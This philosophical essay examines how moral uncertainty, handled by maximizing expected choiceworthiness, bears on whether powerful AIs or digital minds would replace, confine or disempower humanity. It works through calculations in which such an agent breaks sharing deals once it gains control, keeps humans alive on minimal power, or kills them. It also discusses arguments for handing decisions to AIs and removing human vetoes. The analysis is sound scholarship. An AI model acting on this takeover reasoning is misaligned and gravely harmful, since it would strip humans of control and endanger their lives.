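Whether to create super-beneficiaries is a separate question from what we would owe them if they already existed. Populating the future with them is immensely attractive on views that value the creation of good lives. Shulman and Bostrom say that, on such views, failing to do so would be an existential catastrophe because it would drastically reduce the value of the future. The maxim "Minimize existential risk!" could then require avoiding a future in which humans flourish for billions of years but never create such minds.

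Nicholas Agar argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that humans have moral reason to oppose the creation of "posthumans" with greater moral status, power or potential for well-being. Once posthumans existed, their claims to scarce resources would outweigh ours, and we might have to give up everything to them. Agar can accept that those claims would be legitimate. Stronger claims would even strengthen his argument, because they would make the new minds more dangerous to us.

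However, a total utilitarian can grant that the new minds would harm humanity and argue that the new minds' happiness outweighs the harm. One might reply with a person-affecting principle. If this principle is right, we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and we have a duty not to create them if doing so would harm existing people.

This principle offers less protection to later generations. Suppose the harm would come only after a few centuries, and creating the minds would change which people are born in the meantime. No particular person would then be worse off than they would otherwise have been, so the principle gives us no reason to hold back. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the strict version also gives us no reason to limit climate change for future generations, and they think most people would reject it for that reason. A weaker version might give existing people's interests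 extra weight without always putting them first. But if that weight is fixed, enough new minds can still outweigh them.

Other philosophers hold that it is bad to create miserable lives but that we have no general duty to create happy ones. This view would justify large sacrifices to avoid creating digital minds that suffer. But some versions also require the good in the future to outweigh the bad, so they could give us a duty to create many happy super-beneficiaries to make up for suffering elsewhere.

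Shulman and Bostrom see two possible results for someone unsure which of these views is true, depending on how they handle the uncertainty. The most choiceworthy option might be to spend everything on super-beneficiaries, even if they think this is probably not the best use of resources. Or it might be to set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if they think it would probably be better to use everything for super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom find the second result more plausible.

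They don't calculate either result, and it isn't obvious that MEC gives the one they prefer. If resources reserved for humans would do vastly more good elsewhere according to the total view, then for MEC to give that result, giving humans nothing must be a very large loss according to other theories. Otherwise, the total view would overpower those theories as Greaves and Ord describe, except that it would now favour replacing humans instead of protecting them.

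### Once they exist

Person-affecting theories are much less help once super-beneficiaries exist, because these minds are then existing people with their own interests. Shulman and Bostrom think that simple utilitarianism, assuming everyone complies, straightforwardly implies that we ought to transfer all resources to the super-beneficiaries and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful".

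Many theories reject this. Deontologists often say that giving away everything one owns is admirable but not required, and that giving away other people's property is wrong. Someone could also argue that species, like families, may favour their own members. Shulman and Bostrom are wary of this argument because people have used similar ones to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. Favouring one's own community doesn't clearly exclude digital minds, because an AI assistant may be closer to the person it works for than a stranger on the other side of the world.

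Even without utilitarianism, some widely accepted principles would disadvantage humans. If digital minds had an equal claim to a universal basic income and could copy themselves quickly, equal payments would shrink until humans could no longer live on them. If the state instead divided the money to do as much good as possible, most of it would go to minds that are cheaper to support. The same sum could buy a year of life for a digital mind or a day for a human. Digital minds would also win elections and so control taxes and property rights.

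In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman say that society will have to regulate the creation of such voters or modify the rule of one person, one vote. They also say that we should prefer to create minds whose preferences don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population. They want superintelligent digital minds to exist, thrive and help shape the future, but they also want humans to keep a significant share of it, so the utilitarian verdict of 2020 was not a recommendation.

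### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

The idea of having an AI find out what is right has returned in a more detailed form. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Power would go only to AIs that have shown good motives and great philosophical ability, have made good decisions where less was at stake, and are willing to keep revising their values.

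If there are objective moral truths, these AIs should act on them. If there aren't, they should follow a compromise among the theories that humans would accept after ideal reflection. For example, if half of humanity would end up accepting the total view, the AIs would decide as though that view held half the seats in a parliament.

The case for handing over depends on how much good humans would fail to do. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise would achieve less than 10% of the value of the best possible world, and that a world not guided by any moral view would achieve less than 10% as much as the compromise. So if humans stay in charge and don't think hard about ethics, they might lose more than 99% of the possible value. He also thinks humans would probably refuse to create a Repugnant Conclusion world, even if they learned they ought to.

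One worry is that this takes power away from humans. Bentham's Bulldog replies that nearly all future minds will be digital, so keeping humans in power would disenfranchise far more beings than it would protect. Humans could hand over power by giving AIs political rights and letting them become the majority. He thinks democracy may be valuable only because it produces good decisions. He would also let humans keep control of the solar system. He adds that if disenfranchisement is a serious wrong, AIs that reason better than we do about morality would probably recognize that.

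He also cites Bostrom's estimate in *Superintelligence* that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans. He concludes from this that a handover would greatly benefit at least billions of beings for every human who lost a say, and he thinks that this "simply" outweighs the loss.

Losing a vote is much less bad than losing one's life, and Bentham's Bulldog does not propose killing anyone. But his appeal to numbers would work just as well if the humans died, because when billions of beings gain for each human affected, a total utilitarian can accept a much greater loss per human than a vote. His plan protects humans by promising that they keep the solar system. Yet he also says that we should choose what is objectively valuable over our wishes when the two conflict. An AI that became convinced of total utilitarianism might follow that advice and decide that the solar system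 would do more good as hedonium.

A human veto could prevent this, but he thinks it would make decisions worse, like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The analogy works only if humans and AIs have the same goal. A chess beginner wants to win, so she has good reason to trust Carlsen's moves, but a human who wants humanity to survive might not trust an AI that is trying to maximize well-being. Bentham's Bulldog would at least like humans to have some legal process for taking back power after an early handover.

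He answers Grace's question about a morality we don't care about. He argues that just as you already have reason not to drink something if you would refuse it on learning it was poisoned, you have reason to follow the moral truth now if you would care about it after enough reflection. In the comments on Forethought's page, one reader posted an AI-generated objection that learning about the poison doesn't change your ultimate goal of staying alive, while moral reflection might change your ultimate goals. The objection seems fair, since someone who wants humanity to survive may not accept that a future self who no longer wanted this would be better informed.

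Other readers thought the plan left too much power with whoever controls the AIs. A company could build virtuous AIs, wait until they ran every important institution, and then rewrite their values. Bentham's Bulldog answers that AIs under such a company's influence presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and that he supports handing power only to virtuous AIs. But even if an AI is virtuous at the time of the handover, someone could still change its values afterwards.

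Another reader asked what an AI aligned with human values would do if it discovered that those values were wrong. If it kept them, it would not be following the moral truth, but if it gave them up, it might have reason to take control whether or not humans agreed.

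## The 2020 proposal to share resources, tested with numbers

Humans and digital minds might not have to fight over resources, because a very small share of the universe would be enough to make every human extremely rich. Shulman and Bostrom base a compromise on this. They compare three policies:

- **A:** humans get all the resources.
- **B:** super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- **C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

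According to total utilitarianism, C is about 99.99% as good as B. From an ordinary human point of view, C may be more than 90% as desirable as A, because digital minds could create many orders of magnitude more wealth than exists today. If the resources are the ten trillion stars of the Virgo Supercluster, 0.01% of them is a billion stars, or one for every eight people now alive. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that it seems attractive to make both A and B less likely in exchange for a better chance of C, partly as a hedge against moral error. They would also include measures against mass-producing misery in the compromise, even if these left humans somewhat worse off, because such misery is bad according to nearly every moral view.

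Bostrom's idea of reserving one galaxy, the Milky Way, for humans rests on similar reasoning. He calls filling everywhere else with hedonium a "nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)", and humans could live the far longer and richer lives that a friendly superintelligence could give them. Haggstrom suspects that this reasoning is as misguided as justifying a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive and well, though he admits he might be seduced by it himself.

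Fractions can mislead here. One galaxy in a hundred billion is a share ten million times smaller than 0.01%. But the Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, whereas policy C, applied to the supercluster, reserves one billion. Bostrom's smaller fraction therefore contains at least a hundred times as many stars, and on the total view, reserving it loses at least a hundred times as much well-being.

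### Why "nearly best" can still lose

C achieves 99.99% of what B does, but MEC adds up differences in value, so the result depends on how much well-being the other 0.01% would have produced, not on how small a share that is.

Let *V* be the value that the total view sees in giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and *s* the share that C leaves to humans. B is then better than C by *sV* on the total view. (Strictly, one should subtract the well-being that humans get from their share, but digital minds are so much more efficient that this hardly matters.) Suppose the agent has credence *p* in the total view and the rest in a human-protective theory, on which destroying humanity is a loss of *H*. On that theory, C is better than B by *H*. MEC therefore prefers B if

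*p* × *s* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

Setting the two sides equal and solving for *p* gives the break-even credence:

*p*\* = *H* ÷ (*H* + *sV*)

If the agent's credence in the total view is above *p*\*, it leaves humans nothing.

The following values are only illustrative. The unit is the value of one human life on the total view. Let *H* be 10¹³, or ten trillion lives. With about eight billion people alive, this makes killing one person as bad as failing to create 1,250 happy ones. Let *s* be 10⁻⁴, the 0.01% in policy C.

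| | *V* = 10²⁰ | *V* = 10³⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| What the human share costs the total view (*sV*) | 10¹⁶ lives | 10³⁴ lives |
| Break-even credence in the total view | about 0.1% | about 10⁻²¹ |

The smaller value of *V* is roughly the number of people ten billion stars would support at ten billion people each. The larger is Bostrom's 2003 estimate of how many simulated lives the supercluster could support in a century. With the smaller value, someone who is 99.8% sure that the total view is false should still choose B. With the larger, almost no one would have a low enough credence in the total view to favour C.

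A larger *H* could make policy C win, but at a credence of 1% and with *V* at 10³⁸, *H* would have to be about 10³². Killing one person would then be as bad as failing to create more than 10²² happy people. Someone might accept that, particularly if they think that no number of new lives could justify a killing, but it is a much stronger claim than that killing is very seriously wrong. An agent that follows MEC and wants to keep policy C needs either to accept a claim like this or to stop *V* from growing so large, for example by rescaling the theories or capping value.

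### The largest share that humans could keep

The same inequality shows how much MEC would let humans have. Solving it for *s*, the agent prefers sharing to taking everything only if

*s* < (1 − *p*)*H* ÷ *pV*

Suppose the agent has 1% credence in the total view. If *V* is 10²⁰, the limit is about 10⁻⁵. That is a tenth of what policy C offers, but it would still be a hundred million of the supercluster's stars. If *V* is 10³⁸, the limit is about 10⁻²³, which is much less than one star.

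Comparing this with the sunlight that falls on Earth shows how little it is. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, by Yudkowsky, puts Earth's share of the Sun's light at 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰. He got the figure from an AI model, but dividing the area of Earth's disc (radius about 6,370 km) by the area of a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun (about 150 million km) gives nearly the same answer. If the supercluster has ten trillion stars like the Sun, Earth's sunlight is about 4.5 × 10⁻²³ of all their light. At 1% credence and the larger value of *V*, under MEC humans would keep only about a fifth of the sunlight that Earth receives now.

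Yudkowsky argues that a request for a tiny fraction of someone's resources can still be refused. He compares asking a superintelligence for Earth's sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.18. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay. The AIs Yudkowsky has in mind don't care about humans at all. An agent that follows MEC does have a reason to grant the request, because it has some credence in theories that protect humans. But even 99% credence in such a theory may not make that reason strong enough.

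Humans might be able to survive on far less than Earth's present sunlight, however. According to *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a person needs about 100 watts to live, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. On Bostrom's estimate that one star could run 10²⁵ simulated minds, one can work out roughly how many digital lives each reserve would displace in a century:

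| What humans keep for a century | Digital lives forgone | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|
| The Milky Way | 10³⁶ | about 10⁻²³ |
| 0.01% of the supercluster (policy C) | 10³⁴ | about 10⁻²¹ |
| The sunlight that falls on Earth | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | about 0.2% |
| 100 watts for each of 8 billion people | 2 × 10¹⁰ | about 99.8% |

The last row is more encouraging than the rest. On Bostrom's figures, a simulated mind uses about 40 watts, so the energy that keeps one person's body running would support only two or three simulated minds. Even an agent that was 99% sure of the total view would forgo those minds to avoid killing anyone, if killing a person was as bad as losing 1,250 lives.

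So an agent following MEC does not have to choose between destroying humanity and giving it a billion stars. If the agent can offer any share, it will look for the arrangement that avoids *H* with the fewest resources, which might be dreadful for humans. The 100 watts cover only what a body uses, not farmland, houses or anything else that makes a life worth living, and growing food takes far more energy than the food contains. A theory that only forbids killing might allow eight billion people to be kept alive in tanks. A theory on which humans are also entitled to their freedom or their planet would forbid this, but leaving them Earth's sunlight would take more than 200,000 times as much power as the 800 gigawatts.

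The reserve also has to last, and keeping 800 gigawatts for humans for a billion years would displace about 2 × 10¹⁷ digital lives. This lowers the break-even credence from 99.8% to about 0.005% unless *H* also grows with time. *H* might grow if the theory counts every later generation that the agent would have to kill or evict. If the theory counts only people alive now, the agent could care for them until they die, prevent them from having children, and then take everything.

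### When the agent cannot just take everything

All of this assumes the agent can have B if it wants. Shulman and Bostrom had a different situation in mind, where people must decide what to aim for before anyone knows who will be in control. They mention game theory and realpolitik as reasons for C, alongside the risk of moral error and respect for the variety of moral views. Bostrom had also suggested in 2014 that promoting a less ambitious plan might be morally better if the morally best one has no chance of adoption.

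Sometimes B is unavailable because humans would never agree to it, which leaves a choice between A and C. The total view strongly favours C. Suppose the ordinary human view counts the move from A to C as equivalent to losing 10¹² lives, a tenth as bad as humanity's destruction. MEC then prefers C to A at any credence in the total view above about 10⁻⁸ if *V* is 10²⁰, and above about 10⁻²⁶ if *V* is 10³⁸. Keeping everything for humans is therefore even harder to justify under MEC than sharing, which would leave humans only slightly worse off.

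More often, refusing to share would lead to a contest that either side might win. Let *q* be the probability that the contest ends in B, and suppose that it otherwise ends in A, which has almost no value by comparison on the total view. The contest is then worth about *qV*, and C is worth (1 − *s*)*V*. With *s* at 0.01%, a total utilitarian should prefer C unless *q* is above 99.99%. If the chances are even, C is worth almost twice as much as the contest. Because C is nearly as good as B, sharing gives up only a small fraction of *V*, which is a lot of well-being but far less than what a real risk of ending in A puts at stake.

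The human-protective theory also ranks C above the contest unless *q* is very small, since the contest might end in humanity's destruction. Both theories therefore usually rank C higher, and the agent doesn't need to know how to compare their units. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues similarly, for people whose main aim is to reduce suffering, that agents with different values who are competing for power may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything.

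People with different moral views can also gain from a deal when neither side threatens the other. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) introduces the idea of such exchanges, in which each person does something the other cares about more. Policy C has this form because the first small share of resources matters a great deal on the protective theory, and giving it up reduces value on the total view by only a small proportion. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes partial agreement on ethics, combined with some kind of trade or compromise, as the most likely way for humanity to deliberately reach a near-best future.

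But for an agent that already has power over humanity, *q* is close to 1, and the case for compromise mostly disappears. A deal that both sides had good reason to make could collapse for the same reason. Digital minds might accept C while humans still control the hardware, then find a few decades later that they could take the humans' share without any risk. If they follow MEC and have not bound themselves to the deal, they will recalculate and choose B.

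Shulman and Bostrom think it is easy to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do very well, but much harder to stop one side from later overriding the other's interests. One solution they suggest is to create a large majority of digital minds that have good lives, want to uphold the arrangement, and pass this wish on to the minds they design. Such minds would have to care about the arrangement itself, or about the humans. If they only cared about maximizing expected choiceworthiness, they would support the arrangement only as long as doing so maximized it.

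A further question is whether this would be fair to the digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom propose testing each rule by asking whether we would accept it for beings who function and feel as digital minds do but are made of something else or came into existence differently. For instance, if humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, we would probably limit how many each person could make, or require a deposit for their upkeep. If people could copy themselves, we might make the copies share one vote. Similar limits on digital minds might then be acceptable.

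Designing minds to favour human privileges is more troubling, since many people would object to genetically engineering children to be loyal to their parents. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between the cases. Programmers may have no default preferences to leave in place, so they have to choose some for a digital mind. A digital mind might also have no deeper wishes that conflict with those preferences, whereas an engineered child might feel guilty or thwarted all her life.

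The 2020 proposal compares a protected humanity to minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Most people find these costs acceptable, and it would be odd to demand that the elderly justify their pensions by showing that nobody else could get more out of the money. An agent that combines high enough stakes for the total view with a fixed value for *H* makes exactly that demand of humanity. The comparison appeals to people who already reject that way of deciding.

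### Waiting and learning more

An uncertain agent could also leave humanity alone while it studies the question. It could still take the humans' share later, and it would avoid killing them before it was sure, which it could not undo. On the total view, waiting also seems to sacrifice little value. If the supercluster would support minds for a billion years, a century's delay would lose one ten-millionth of that value, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that a utilitarian should accept far longer delays to make success a little more likely.

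But under MEC it makes no difference that the fraction is small, just as it made none with policy C. Delaying settlement of the supercluster by a century loses about 10³⁸ simulated lives, and anyone who wants the agent to wait has to say what it might learn that would justify that loss.

MacAskill and colleagues compare moral information to a weather forecast, which has expected value for an ice-cream seller only if it might change his decision about renting a stall. An agent that currently prefers B to C would still choose B if it learned that the total view is true. If it learned instead that the protective theory is true, it would switch to C and gain *H*. So before the agent starts studying, certainty about which theory is true is worth (1 − *p*)*H* to it, while the expected loss from a delay is *p* times the value lost in the meantime.

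If the agent has 1% credence in the total view and *H* is 10¹³, certainty is worth about 10¹³ lives. Bostrom estimates that delay loses 10²⁹ lives a second, or 10²⁷ when weighted by the agent's credence. On these figures, the agent should wait at most about a hundred-trillionth of a second, even to settle the question for good.

No one is likely to settle it, and less reliable information is worth less. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a foundation with $10 million to spend on either malaria nets or better conditions for hens. Its leader is 99% sure that the hens' conditions don't matter, but if they do, helping the hens is much better. She should be willing to pay $3.7 million to know for certain. If she expects the philosophical literature to be right about such questions 90% of the time, consulting it is worth about $2.3 million to her. At 75%, it is worth about $300,000. At 70%, it is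 worth nothing, because she would still give the money to malaria nets even if the literature favoured the hens.

The agent with power over humanity can be in the same position. Suppose it has 1% credence in the total view, and a source that is right 90% of the time rejects that view. The agent's credence should fall to about 0.11%. If *V* is 10²⁰, that is still just above the break-even credence for policy C, so the agent still chooses B. If *V* is 10³⁸, it would take about 20 such verdicts, all independent, to change its choice. Moral philosophers read one another and share many intuitions, so it's hard to see where 20 independent verdicts would come from. More study would probably not change what such an agent does to humans.

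The total view also gives the agent reasons to wait, though. The agent might be wrong about which minds can feel anything, or about what makes a life good, and filling the supercluster with the wrong minds would be an enormous waste. If a century of study gave the agent even a 1 in 100,000 chance of avoiding a mistake that would lose a tenth of *V*, the expected gain would be ten times the loss from the delay. MacAskill and colleagues give a more general reason to wait, which is that every past generation did terrible things because of false moral beliefs, and it would be surprising if ours were the first to get morality even broadly right. They would like society to spend much more on working out what is right.

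The agent could put off deciding what to do with the stars and still take Earth from humans now to use for its research. On the total view, it should spare humans only if they help it learn, or would be useful if its plans for digital minds turned out to be mistaken.

If the agent discovers that digital minds feel nothing, it will want biological people instead, and Bostrom thought the supercluster could support about 10²³ of them at a time. Leaving Earth its sunlight for a century would mean 4.5 × 10¹⁵ fewer digital lives. On the total view, that loss is worth accepting if there is more than about a 1 in 20 million chance that digital minds feel nothing and that the agent, having destroyed humanity, would be unable to create any biological people for at least a century. An agent that has only just begun to study consciousness could hardly rule that out.

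On the total view, this is a reason to keep humanity going, but doing so doesn't require eight billion people. A few thousand might be enough, or frozen embryos and machines that could raise the children. The case for keeping everyone else alive would still depend on *H*, and on whether anything the agent might learn could lower its credence in the total view below the break-even point.

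## Theories that protect humans with equally large stakes, 2006 to 2024

In the calculations so far, *H*, the loss that a human-protective theory assigns to humanity's destruction, stayed at ten trillion lives while *V* rose from 10²⁰ to 10³⁸. The total view was therefore bound to outweigh the protective theory eventually. A protective theory would do better if *H* rose along with *V*.

According to Greaves and Ord, an opposing theory can avoid being outweighed by the total view in the extinction case only if it favours the risky option more and more strongly, without limit, as the future population under threat grows. The Reverse Total View would do so, but it has no defenders. In the replacement case, such a theory would have to treat killing or displacing humans as a greater loss the more minds could take their place.

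A theory can keep offsetting the total view as *V* grows only if its stakes grow at least in proportion to *V*. Stakes that rose with the square root of *V* would also grow without limit, but only tenfold each time *V* grew a hundredfold, so the total view would still outweigh the theory once *V* was large enough. If the stakes stayed at a fixed fraction of *V*, the result would depend on whether the agent's credence in the theory was high enough to offset its smaller stakes.

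### People who already exist

Person-affecting theories seem to put too little at stake to protect humans. If they count only the people alive now, only eight billion ordinary lifetimes can be lost, however many digital minds the stars could power.

But those lifetimes might be very long if, as Bostrom thought possible, some people now alive share in the settlement of space. If everyone alive now could live in good health for a billion years, they would have the equivalent of 8 × 10¹⁶ hundred-year lives to lose. Keeping them all on 100 watts for that long would displace about 2 × 10¹⁷ digital lives. This helps with the problem of making a reserve last, because if the same people live through the whole period, what they stand to lose grows at the same rate as the number of digital lives displaced. Even with no extra weight for the wrong of killing, the agent should supply the 100 watts unless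 its credence in the total view is above about 29%, whether the period is a century or a billion years.

Long lives don't make existing people's stakes grow with the number of stars. Ten times as many stars would support ten times as many digital minds, but existing people would have no more years to live. For their stakes to keep pace, they would have to turn the extra stars into extra well-being for themselves. Dividing the supercluster equally would give each person 1,250 stars, enough to run about 10²⁸ simulated minds. It is hard to believe that one person could get as much out of that share as 10²⁸ separate people could.

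### Prohibitions that give way

Many people who accept a ban on killing also think it allows exceptions when enough is at stake. On this view, which philosophers call moderate or threshold deontology, it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save five, but perhaps not to save a million.

The earlier calculations favoured such theories, because they counted the killing of humanity as a loss of *H* but ignored any value that the same theory might assign to new minds. Suppose a threshold deontologist thinks that digital lives are good, and that killing one person is as bad as failing to create 1,250 happy ones. On her theory, giving super-beneficiaries everything is better than policy C (leaving humans 0.01%) by *sV* − *H*. If *V* is 10²⁰, this is 10¹⁶ − 10¹³, which is almost exactly the total view's figure. So someone with no credence in total utilitarianism could still conclude that humanity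 should be replaced.

She could avoid this by giving no weight to lives that would not otherwise begin, or by denying that such lives can override the ban. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* offers some support for the second option. He criticises what he calls the Stakes Principle, which Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had used to argue that we often ought to do whatever is best for the far future. According to the principle, when a great deal of value is at stake, bans on harming people and permissions to favour one's own interests tend to be comparatively insignificant, so one ought to do what is best. Most people find this natural because they think of moral reasons as weights on a pair of scales.

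Mogensen's main counterexample comes from T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under electrical equipment at a television station and is getting painful shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think we should rescue him no matter how many people are watching. But if each viewer's enjoyment has some value and these values add up, leaving Jones there is the better outcome when the audience is large enough.

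Mogensen argues against the reply that rescuing Jones is always the better outcome. He claims that sparing a much larger group a pain slightly milder than Jones's is better than rescuing Jones, that sparing an even larger group a pain slightly milder than that is better still, and so on until the harm is only an interrupted football match. If "better than" is transitive, sparing enough viewers the interruption is better than rescuing Jones.

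The same steps don't show that we *ought* to leave him there, because "ought to do this rather than that" is not transitive. Mogensen borrows an example in which a runaway train is heading towards five people. You ought to divert it towards one person, whom it will kill, rather than let it kill the five. You ought to let it kill the five rather than stop it by pushing that same person into its path, even if she would survive with a life barely worth living. But it is not true that you ought to divert the train rather than push her, since pushing her is better for her and worse for nobody.

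This is a good argument against the Stakes Principle as a general rule, but it doesn't protect humans from super-beneficiaries, because the viewers each lose an hour of football, whereas each new mind would gain a whole life. Mogensen himself thinks nobody should refuse to vaccinate billions of people to save one identified patient.

Mogensen gives more weight to a case in which the choice affects who comes to exist. Hiroko has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind, and if she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. Assuming that blindness makes a life go less well, it would be better if she waited. Mogensen thinks one can still reasonably deny that she has to. She is allowed to have a blind child rather than no child, and to have no child rather than a sighted one, so anyone who says she is not allowed to have the blind child rather than the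 sighted one has to explain why. He considers several explanations and finds none satisfactory. If she is allowed to conceive without waiting once, presumably she is allowed to do so every time, and with enough repetitions the total value she gives up can be as large as one likes.

Nearly all of the gain from replacing humanity would also go to minds that would not otherwise exist. If Mogensen is right, a deontologist can say that the ban on killing holds however many such minds would be created.

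An agent certain of that theory would spare us, because no amount of value would change its verdict. An uncertain agent also needs to know how wrong the killing is, and the fact that a ban is absolute doesn't necessarily make breaking it more wrong. If killing everyone is as bad as losing 10¹³ lives when *V* is 10²⁰, it is presumably no worse when *V* is 10³⁸, so the total view still outweighs the theory in the uncertain agent's decision.

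### Absolute prohibitions

Some deontologists think murder is wrong whatever the consequences. The natural way to represent this in an expected-value calculation is to give murder a choiceworthiness of minus infinity. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith examined how such theories apply under uncertainty in a 2006 paper, *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which gives the lie a choiceworthiness of +9.99, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Because 1% of minus infinity is still minus infinity, maximising expected choiceworthiness requires him to let the ten people die.

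That seems absurd in Doug's case, but it looks like the protection humanity needs. If the agent had even one-in-a-trillion credence in an absolute ban on killing, no value of *V* could justify replacing us. The agent can't easily dismiss the ban, either. MacAskill and colleagues reject absolutism, but they think it would be overconfident to give it zero or even infinitely small credence, since philosophers such as Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe seem to have held it.

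But other absolute theories deserve some credence too. Doug should give a little credence to a view on which it is absolutely wrong not to save the ten, and the agent should give a little to a view on which it is absolutely wrong to withhold life from beings who would have been blissfully happy. Each option then has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, so its expected choiceworthiness is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues say that this "simply breaks MEC".

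The agent would get little guidance even if a ban on killing were its only absolute theory. Anything it does with a billion stars has some chance of killing someone. If any chance of a killing is infinitely bad in expectation, policy C also scores minus infinity and ranks no better than killing everyone. Baker cites a similar observation by Alan Hájek about Pascal's wager, the argument that we should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Every option has some chance of ending in belief, so by Pascal's reasoning every option seems to have infinite expected utility.

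Part of this problem comes from using arithmetic in which adding to infinity or multiplying it by a positive number leaves it unchanged. Eddy Keming Chen and Daniel Rubio have proposed using surreal numbers instead. In surreal arithmetic, if ω is an infinite amount, then ω + 1 is greater than ω, half of ω is less than ω, and ω − ω is 0. An agent with 2% credence in an absolute ban on replacing humans and 1% in an absolute duty to replace them can then value replacement at −0.02ω + 0.01ω = −0.01ω. This is negative, so the agent spares humanity. The agent can also rank a small chance of killing someone above a certainty of killing everyone.

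However, 0.01ω is still larger than any finite number. The agent's other 97% of credence might be in theories on which killing humanity is a terrible but finite wrong, and those theories would only break ties. If the 2% and the 1% changed places, the agent would kill everyone. As Baker puts it, surreal numbers prevent the paralysis but still let infinite-stakes theories swamp the rest. The total view may have infinite stakes too, since a world with infinitely many happy minds has infinite total well-being. Any credence that the agent could bring about such a world would add another ω term in favour of doing so.

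MacAskill and colleagues suggest two other ways to limit absolutism's influence. One is to treat it as only ranking options, with no measure of how much worse lying is than letting people die. It then can't swamp other theories, but a nonzero credence in it, however small, is also no longer enough to protect humans.

Their other suggestion uses two kinds of value, where any amount of the first outweighs any amount of the second. Utilitarianism and absolutism might agree about the badness of a lie, rather than about the value of saving a life as one would usually assume. On that version of utilitarianism, the ten lives count as value of the first kind, and saving them matters far more than avoiding one lie. Doug should lie if his credence in that version is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism.

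The same approach that saves Doug's ten people would lead the agent to replace humanity. Suppose a version of the total view agrees with the absolutist about how bad it is to kill someone, and that on this version killing one person is as bad as losing one life. For the absolutist, eight billion killings count against replacing us. If *V* is 10³⁸, then on this version of the total view 10³⁴ lives count in favour, measured in the same kind of value. The agent should replace us if its credence in this version is more than about 10⁻²⁴ times its credence in the ban.

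### Adding up human lives only

Someone could apply the total view's arithmetic only to humans. This human-only total view meets Greaves and Ord's condition, because more stars can support more people.

But the same stars could run 10¹⁵ times as many simulated minds, and the ratio between the two theories' stakes is the same for any number of stars and any human share. For expected choiceworthiness to protect humans, an agent would have to be 10¹⁵ times as confident in the human-only view as in the total view, so even a one-in-a-trillion credence in the total view would be enough to favour replacing them.

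A quadrillion-to-one weighting in favour of humans would also balance the two sides. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that many philosophers accept degrees of moral status, so the same pain might matter less in a mouse than in a person. But that is a much weaker claim than saying that a digital mind as thoughtful and sensitive as we are matters a quadrillion times less than we do.

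The alternative is to count more minds as human. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but many billions of minds running on computers, all derived from scans of human brains, with psychologies and virtual bodies much like ours. Many people would not think of this as human extinction. If these minds count as human, the human-only view's stakes are comparable to the total view's. If the best possible minds would get ten times as much well-being as human-like ones from the same resources, the agent should use those resources for human-like minds when its credence in the human-only view is more than nine times its credence in the total view. For an agent with 1% credence in the total view, any credence above 9% in the human-only view would be enough.

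That protects a kind of mind, but not necessarily anyone alive today. The agent could kill all eight billion of us and run 10³⁸ simulated people who resemble us. Mogensen thinks the right definition of "human" depends on why one cares about human survival. Someone who wants to conserve a valuable thing that already exists will require minds and bodies like those of present people. Others may care more that our descendants' values developed from ours in ways we could endorse, however strange those descendants become.

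The first attitude is a form of conservatism about value, which gives a reason not to replace a good thing even with a better one. But the reason to keep humanity presumably doesn't get stronger as the possible replacement improves. If so, conservatism adds a fixed amount to *H*, and the total view outweighs it just as it outweighs the other theories with fixed stakes.

### Suffering and inequality

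Stakes can also grow without limit on theories mainly about preventing suffering. The philosopher Teruji Thomas discusses the Asymmetry, the view that we ought to avoid creating bad lives but have no duty to create good ones. On this view, if some digital minds would have bad lives, every extra star given to them makes things worse.

Suppose a fraction *f* of the new lives would be as bad as the rest are good. On the Asymmetry, using the humans' share for digital minds is worse by *f* × *sV*, while on the total view it is better by (1 − 2*f*) × *sV*. Both amounts are proportional to *sV*, so the size of the universe no longer affects the choice. With 1% credence in the total view, the agent should leave that share alone if 5% of the lives would be bad and its credence in the Asymmetry is above 18%. If only one life in a thousand would be bad, no credence in the Asymmetry is high enough to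 justify leaving the share alone.

An agent skilled enough to fill galaxies with minds could probably make *f* very small, for example by leaving out the capacity to suffer. Even when the Asymmetry rules out creating the new minds, it gives the agent no reason to leave the stars to humans, who would also have some miserable children. The agent could remove us and leave our stars empty. A theory that counts only suffering would be even worse for us, because we suffer, unlike Bostrom's hedonium.

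Theories about inequality are also unlikely to help. Mogensen distinguishes measures that average the gaps between people from measures that add them up. As the population grows, the second kind comes to dominate for the same reason that the total view dominates the average view, and it counts against human survival. It would also count against policy C, because if a few humans share the universe with vastly happier minds, a large gap separates each human from each of those minds. The agent could close all of these gaps by removing the humans.

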